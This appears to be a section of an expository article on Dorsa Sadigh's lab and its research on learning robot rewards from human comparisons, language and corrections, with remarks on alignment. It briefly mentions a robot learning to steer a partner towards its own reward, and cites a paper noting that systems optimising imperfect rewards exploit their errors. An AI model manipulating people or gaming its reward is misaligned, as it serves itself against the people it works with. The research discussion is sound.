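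Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the robot receives it, but seeing one first lets the robot choose better questions. In 100 simulated runs per task, this order was consistently slightly better. Even a skilled demonstration may mislead the robot, however. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chandrayee Basu and others, which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they themselves drive.

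### Curved rewards and people who disagree

All of this work still modelled reward as a weighted sum of features, which can't represent some simple preferences. In Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, a robot arm plays a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the user. Speed and angle describe every shot, but a weighted sum of the two can only rise or fall steadily as either increases, so it can't favour a target in the middle. A designer could add the distance to each target as a feature, but would have to know in advance what matters.

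Their alternative is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that shots with similar features have similar rewards. This similarity in reward falls off as exp(−θd²), where d is the distance between the features and θ sets how quickly the reward can change. An answer about two shots therefore also shifts the estimates for similar shots, and the reward can have as many peaks as the answers support. Since answers reveal only differences in reward, the method sets the reward at one arbitrary point to zero.

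After an answer, the exact belief is no longer a Gaussian process, so the program approximates it with one centred on the most probable reward function. It then chooses the next question by information gain. In simulations and a user study with the mini-golf robot, the method needed less data than the alternatives tested. The number of features must be small, and someone still has to choose them.

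A single reward function, however flexible, also fails if the answers come from people with different aims. Suppose half of a group ranks three trajectories A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison comes out 50/50, as it would if nobody had a preference. Full rankings show the two groups, because only two of the six possible orders appear. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), Vivek Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, including Sadigh, used rankings to learn a mixture of reward functions. They tested the method on a lunar-landing game and a Fetch robot with users whose preferences differed.

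### The person as a partner

The logistic formula of the noisy-rational model treats mistakes as random, but people facing risk err in a consistent direction. Most take a certain $100 over an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Minae Kwon, Bıyık and colleagues in Sadigh's lab gave robots a model from behavioural economics, cumulative prospect theory, that describes how people distort gains and probabilities. In their user studies, it predicted people's suboptimal choices more accurately than the noisy-rational model, and robots that used it collaborated more safely and efficiently.

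Partners also change their strategy between encounters, which the 2016 driving planner did not allow for. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), by Annie Xie, Dylan Losey and colleagues, including Sadigh, describes a robot that compresses each encounter into a short numerical summary of the other agent's strategy. The robot learns how its own behaviour alters the partner's next strategy, then steers the partner towards strategies that raise the robot's own reward over a series of encounters. In several simulations and a real game of air hockey, the method did better than the alternatives and the robot learned to influence its opponent. Because the robot pursues its own reward, the earlier question about manipulation applies here too.

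### Learning more than the robot needs

Information gain treats all knowledge about the weights as equally useful. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), Bıyık and Berkeley researchers including Dragan argue that this wastes questions. Many different weights produce the same behaviour, and some weights affect only a few trajectories. For example, a delivery robot that will never encounter stairs gains nothing from learning how its owner feels about them.

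Their method lets the designer define what makes two reward functions alike, such as predicting the same answers or ranking trajectories the same way. It then picks the question expected to make the reward functions that remain plausible most alike. The designer can measure similarity on the trajectories the robot will encounter in use, even if the questions come from somewhere else. Choosing questions by information gain is a special case of this method.

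Ellis and colleagues tested the method on rewards that had to transfer to a new setting, such as from one model of robotic feeding arm to another, and report improvements of up to 85% over information gain. In another test, a program rather than a robot learned what makes a good comment on a Reddit forum about pets' health and applied it to a forum about philosophy. The comments were real, but the preferences came from 50 randomly generated weight vectors, and no person answered questions in any of the experiments.

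### Simulated people

Most comparisons between query rules in this literature use simulated people, whose answers usually follow the formula the learner assumes. In most of the 2018 batch tests, those answers contained no errors. Such tests can show which rule works best if people follow the formula, but they can't check that assumption, and the work on risk gives a reason to doubt it. The user studies are somewhat reassuring, because information gain beat volume removal with real participants as well as simulated ones. But they compare only a few methods, on simple tasks, with 10 to 15 people each.

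The usual measure of accuracy in the simulations is the cosine between the learned weights and the true ones, which comes from Sadigh's 2017 paper. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) show in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that it can be a poor guide to behaviour. In one of their examples, a robot plans a path by trading length against jerkiness, and the user gives each a weight of 0.5. The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have a cosine of 0.98. With one goal location, the first estimate leads to a reward of −5.92 and the second to −6.36, when the best possible is −5.84. With another goal, only the second is optimal.

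Across three robot tasks, including the lab's driving simulator, the average correlation between the cosine and the reward the robot earned was only 0.41 to 0.45. Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew their estimates at random instead of learning them, so these figures may not hold for the good estimates that a learner reaches after many questions. Their theoretical result does cover good estimates. For any cosine below 1, however close, there are problems in which the robot's behaviour is arbitrarily far from the best.

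## Since 2022: language models, Google DeepMind and remarks on alignment

The earlier methods estimate a reward function and then have the robot maximise it. Since 2022 Sadigh's lab has also trained robots on comparisons without a separate reward function, and has used language models to work out what a person wants. Training without a separate reward function grew out of a doubt about what people judge when they compare two trajectories.

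### What people compare

The 2017 formula assumes that people favour the trajectory with the larger summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape lowers the second clip's sum, and the crash in the first hasn't happened yet, so the first clip has the higher sum. Most people would presumably choose the second.

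Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far a behaviour falls short of the best one available. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward that the best behaviour would collect from that state onwards. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V(start) = −5. Two steps towards the goal cost 2 points and leave the robot where V = −3, so the regret is 0. Two steps away from the goal also cost 2 points but leave it where V = −7, so the regret is 4. Summed reward predicts a 50/50 answer. Regret, put through the same logistic formula, predicts that people pick the first clip 98% of the time.

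Answers based on summed reward can also leave the robot's goal undetermined. If every step in this example earned a point instead of costing one, comparisons between clips of equal length would give the same results, but the robot would do best by never reaching the goal. Answers based on regret would change, because the best behaviour has changed. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always identify the best behaviour, and that unlimited answers based on summed reward sometimes do not.

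To see how people answer, they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers learned a delivery game in which every move had a value in dollars, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model predicted held-out answers with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the models typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so regret did only slightly better.

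The regret model also produced near-optimal behaviour more often when there were few answers to learn from, though both models always did with large training sets. The experiment took place in a small grid world, and the participants, unlike a robot's owner, had been taught the reward function. The study is also not fully independent of the Stanford work that builds on it. Sadigh was not an author, but W. Bradley Knox and Scott Niekum were, and both later wrote a paper with her that relies on the regret model.

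This criticism applies only partly to her 2017 method. Both drives in a query began in the same state, so V(start) cancels out. They can still differ in V(end), since a drive of five time steps can easily end just before a crash.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why methods based on summed reward often work anyway. If people answer by regret, such a method learns each action's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so a robot that treats the exact advantage as its reward still behaves optimally. But estimates contain errors, and if the estimated advantages in a loop of actions wrongly add up to more than 0, the robot may repeat the loop indefinitely.

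### Training the policy directly

If the answers already show which actions are best, the robot may not need a reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a training method, usually called CPL. Joey Hejna was then a doctoral student in Sadigh's lab, and Sadigh is the paper's last author.

CPL uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a robot earns something extra for keeping its choices varied. In this setting, a known result connects advantage to the best policy:

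A(s, a) = α log π(a|s)

Here A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that the best policy takes that action, and α sets how much variety is worth. An action that the best policy rarely takes therefore has high regret. This lets Hejna and colleagues replace the unknown regret with the log-probabilities of the policy they are training. Let S be the sum of α log π(a|s) over the steps of a clip, with later steps discounted. The loss for one comparison is

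loss = −log [ exp(S(preferred)) / (exp(S(preferred)) + exp(S(rejected))) ]

For example, suppose two clips have two steps each, with α = 1 and no discounting. The current policy gives the actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip B 0.2 and 0.1. Then exp(S) is 0.2 for A and 0.02 for B, so the policy implies a 91% chance that the person prefers A. The loss is 0.10 if the person prefers A and 2.40 if they prefer B, in which case training shifts probability towards B's actions. The training is ordinary supervised learning, with no trial and error by the robot.

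Direct Preference Optimization, a 2023 method, fine-tunes language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. Hejna and colleagues show that it is a special case of CPL in which the two clips being compared each have one step and start from the same state.

Many policies, including some that favour actions found in none of the clips, fit a limited set of comparisons equally well. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's score by a number between 0 and 1. Training can then lower the loss by making all the recorded actions more likely, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

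They tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, using clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. When the policy received the simulator's state directly and each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it did about as well as the main baseline, P-IQL, which learns a reward function and then applies reinforcement learning. When the researchers labelled every possible pair of clips, CPL beat P-IQL on four of the six image tasks and tied on another. CPL trained in 10.2 hours and had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for P-IQL.

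The labels in these tests came from a program that judged clips by regret, so they matched CPL's central assumption. Hejna and colleagues also used existing sets of human answers about simulated walking and hopping robots, with less consistent results (higher scores are better):

| Data | Human answers | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
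| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Preference Transformer also learns a reward function first. CPL may have done poorly on the second row because one person gave those answers by following a rule planned in advance, and the rule may not have tracked regret. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that CPL can do badly when people judge by something other than regret. CPL did need a second model in these tests, because the researchers first trained a model to predict the human answers and used it to label many more pairs.

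CPL solves a different problem from the 2017 method. It can train a neural network from camera images, but it does not try to choose informative questions, and the sparser MetaWorld data sets contained up to about 10,000 comparisons. Hejna and colleagues regard active question selection as complementary. Giving up the reward function also has drawbacks. A policy is much harder for a designer to read than a short list of weights. The weights can also be reused on a robot with a different body, whereas the regret behind a policy depends on what that particular robot can do.

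### Telling the robot in words

A sentence can give a robot far more information than a comparison can, if the robot can interpret it. In *Interactive Learning and Control in the Era of Large Models*, a talk for the IEEE Control Systems Society, Sadigh argued that value alignment and reward design "can have solutions beyond active preference-based learning" because language models supply so much context. She also gave the talk at the NUS AI Lab in Singapore.

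*Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), by Minae Kwon, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, including Sadigh, describes a way to use a language model to reward an agent during training. The user describes the desired behaviour in a prompt or gives a few examples of it. A program then turns what the agent just did into text, and the language model judges, yes or no, whether it fits what the user asked for. That judgment becomes the agent's reward. The tests used simple economic games and a negotiation task. In the negotiation task, a user might want a stubborn negotiator, and stubbornness is easier to describe in words than to write as a formula.

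The person now has much less to do, but the agent maximises a language model's interpretation of the request. If the model misinterprets a word, it will probably do so in every episode. Collecting more answers from the same model can't correct this kind of error, although collecting more answers from a person can compensate for random mistakes.

Comparisons can help to catch such errors. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), Jaden Clark, Hejna and Sadigh use a language model to propose several gaits for a four-legged robot from the user's description of the style they want, then refine the result using the user's preferences among those gaits. The description narrows the search to roughly the right region, much as a demonstration did in the lab's 2019 work, and the comparisons settle details that are hard to put into words.

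People also use language to correct a robot while it moves. *"No, to the Right"* (2023), by Yuchen Cui, Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues, has a person steer a robot arm with a simple controller and speak when something goes wrong. The correction changes how the arm responds to the controller, so that a small push now moves it in the direction the person meant.

*Vocal Sandbox* (2024), by Jennifer Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, including Sadigh, lets a person teach a robot during a shared task such as packing gift bags. A language model translates each spoken request into a short program built from skills the robot already has. If the request includes something unfamiliar, the person can teach it at the appropriate level:

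- A new routine, such as packing an object away, can be explained in words as a sequence of known skills.
- For an unfamiliar object, the person marks its position in the camera image.
- A new movement requires a physical demonstration, in which the person guides the arm.

The robot keeps what it has learned for later requests. Before it moves, the interface shows the person the plan and the intended motion. This check matters because people can't tell that a request has been translated into the wrong program until they see what it would make the arm do. The system's successor, *ProVox* (2025), lets users describe their goals and preferences at the start. The robot then suggests helpful actions without waiting for each instruction.

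The two systems store the person's wishes as text and as small programs instead of estimating weights for a reward function. Text and programs are easier to inspect than weights, but they give little indication of how to trade one wish off against another.

### Knowing when to ask for help

A robot that follows spoken instructions also needs to recognise when one is ambiguous. If someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, it should ask which one. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren, Anushri Dixit and colleagues, including Sadigh, decide when the robot should ask by using conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error rates to a model's guesses.

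The language model lists several possible actions and gives each a probability. Engineers first test it on tasks where they know the right action. Suppose they have 99 such tasks and want the robot to be right 90% of the time. They choose a cut-off, say 0.2, that the right action's probability reached in 90 of the 99 tasks. On a new task, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. If only one is left, it goes ahead, and otherwise it asks for help. If all 100 tasks are ranked by the probability the model gave the right action, the new task is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the right action stays on the list at least 90% of the time.

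The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though the robot then asks more often. But it requires new tasks to resemble the calibration tasks, so it may not hold if the robot moves to a different home. It also covers only the choice of action, not whether the gripper drops the bowl while carrying it out. Asking has a narrower purpose here than in the information-gain methods. The robot asks in order to decide what to do now, and may learn nothing lasting about the person.

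### Google DeepMind and generalist robots

In addition to her Stanford post, Sadigh has worked at Google DeepMind. Her 2025 biography for the *Early Career Spotlight* at Robotics: Science and Systems describes her as "also a research scientist" there. *Gemini Robotics*, the company's March 2025 report on robot models by Abeyruwan, Ainslie and colleagues, lists her as an author. She also appears in the long list of contributors to Comanici, Bieber and colleagues' *Gemini 2.5*, from July 2025. Neither list specifies what she contributed.

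Several people credited on the *Gemini Robotics* report, among them Chuyuan Fu, Sean Kirmani and Leonard Hasenclever, had already written *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* with Sadigh in 2023. In it, a language model translates an instruction into a reward function, which a motion planner maximises. Her Stanford profile gives no reason for her current partial leave.

Much of her recent research concerns generalist robot policies, single policies that can carry out many tasks, often on more than one type of robot. She co-authored two open-source examples from 2024, *Octo* and *OpenVLA*. In her 2025 talk at Robotics: Science and Systems, she presented RT-H, which has the robot predict a short description in words of its next movement before it moves. Different tasks share many of these small movements, so a description such as "move the arm forward" lets the policy combine data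 from those tasks.

These policies learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so the quality of the recordings matters a great deal. *Re-Mix* (2024), led by Hejna, learns how much weight to give each part of a large robot data set, aiming to improve performance where the policy is worst. Policies trained with its weights performed over 40% better on average than those trained with equal weights, and over 20% better than those trained with weights chosen by people. *Re-Mix* addresses which recordings a robot should learn from, whereas the lab's 2017 work addressed which comparison to show a person next.

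Stanford ILIAD's publications page lists eleven papers dated 2026, which continue in this direction. Four are about reinforcement learning, including *EXPO* and *Value Flows*. *RoboCade* turns the collection of robot data into a game, and another paper generates training data with video models. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* classifies the ways a test can differ from training. Sadigh said in the 2025 talk that the taxonomy covers semantic, visual and behavioural changes. For a robot trained to put a carrot on a plate, these might be a reworded instruction, different lighting, or a plate on a higher shelf that requires a different reach. Such tests can show where a policy fails, but they are far from the proofs that she and Seshia hoped for in 2016.

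None of the eleven titles mentions preferences. The last paper whose title does is from February 2025 and is about quadruped gaits. Learning from people remains a theme, but in recent work people mostly supply demonstrations, instructions and corrections.

According to the lab's *People* page, Kwon and Andy Shih went to Anthropic after leaving the lab, and three other former members went to Google DeepMind.

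### Remarks on alignment

When Sadigh talks about safety, she usually means the safety of robots that are close to people. In a 2021 interview for Computer Vision News' *Women in Science*, she described the lab's aim as robots that can "safely and reliably interact with people". She singled out repeated encounters, in which robots and people develop new conventions. In February 2022 she appeared on the Stanford podcast *The Future of Everything*. Stanford HAI's *How Do You Build a Better Robot?* (2022) summarises her subject as training robots to understand people and giving people the skills to work with robots. The podcast episode's chapter list includes human biases, bounded rationality and prospect theory, which also feature in the lab's work on people facing risk.

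She has used the vocabulary of alignment more directly since then, as in a 2023 talk titled *Aligning Robots with Human Preferences*. In slides for a Stanford lecture, *Interactive Learning in the Era of Large Models*, she begins with the drawbacks of expert demonstrations, then calls for learned representations of human preferences, with an arrow leading to the word "Reward". So she still taught reward functions even as her lab found ways to do without them.

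The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that focuses on risks from powerful technologies, recommended $250,000 for Sadigh's project *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* in its 2018 AGI Safety Grant Program. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, but the project's abstract is about robot arms and self-driving cars. The plan was to learn a mixture of reward functions from a varied group of people, and to study what happens when people act in ways that the learned rewards don't explain. Open Philanthropy also recommended $6,500 to bring outside experts to an AI safety seminar she led at Stanford. It filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, but that category doesn't show what Sadigh herself thinks of those risks.

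Her 2025 remarks are mainly about capability. At a robotics conference she helped organise that April, she said that advances in language models and other foundation models could now influence robots in the physical world, and she credited better hardware, according to Stanford HAI (2025).

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is the most critical paper on human feedback that Sadigh has co-written. Stephen Casper and Xander Davies are listed first among its 32 authors, who also include Bıyık and Dragan. With so many authors, it is a poor guide to what any one of them would emphasise, but its criticisms apply to much of the work described here. The paper separates problems that better engineering might solve from those that the approach cannot overcome by itself. Two of the latter are that people cannot reliably judge performance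 on tasks that are too hard for them, and that a single reward function cannot represent a society whose members disagree. A system that optimises an imperfect reward hard enough will also tend to exploit the reward's errors.

Sadigh's lab had already worked on part of this in 2021. Its work on rankings can reveal that a group is divided, but someone still has to decide whose preferences the robot should follow. Casper and his co-authors conclude that human feedback should be one safeguard among several, and they call on companies to disclose how they use it so that outsiders can check.
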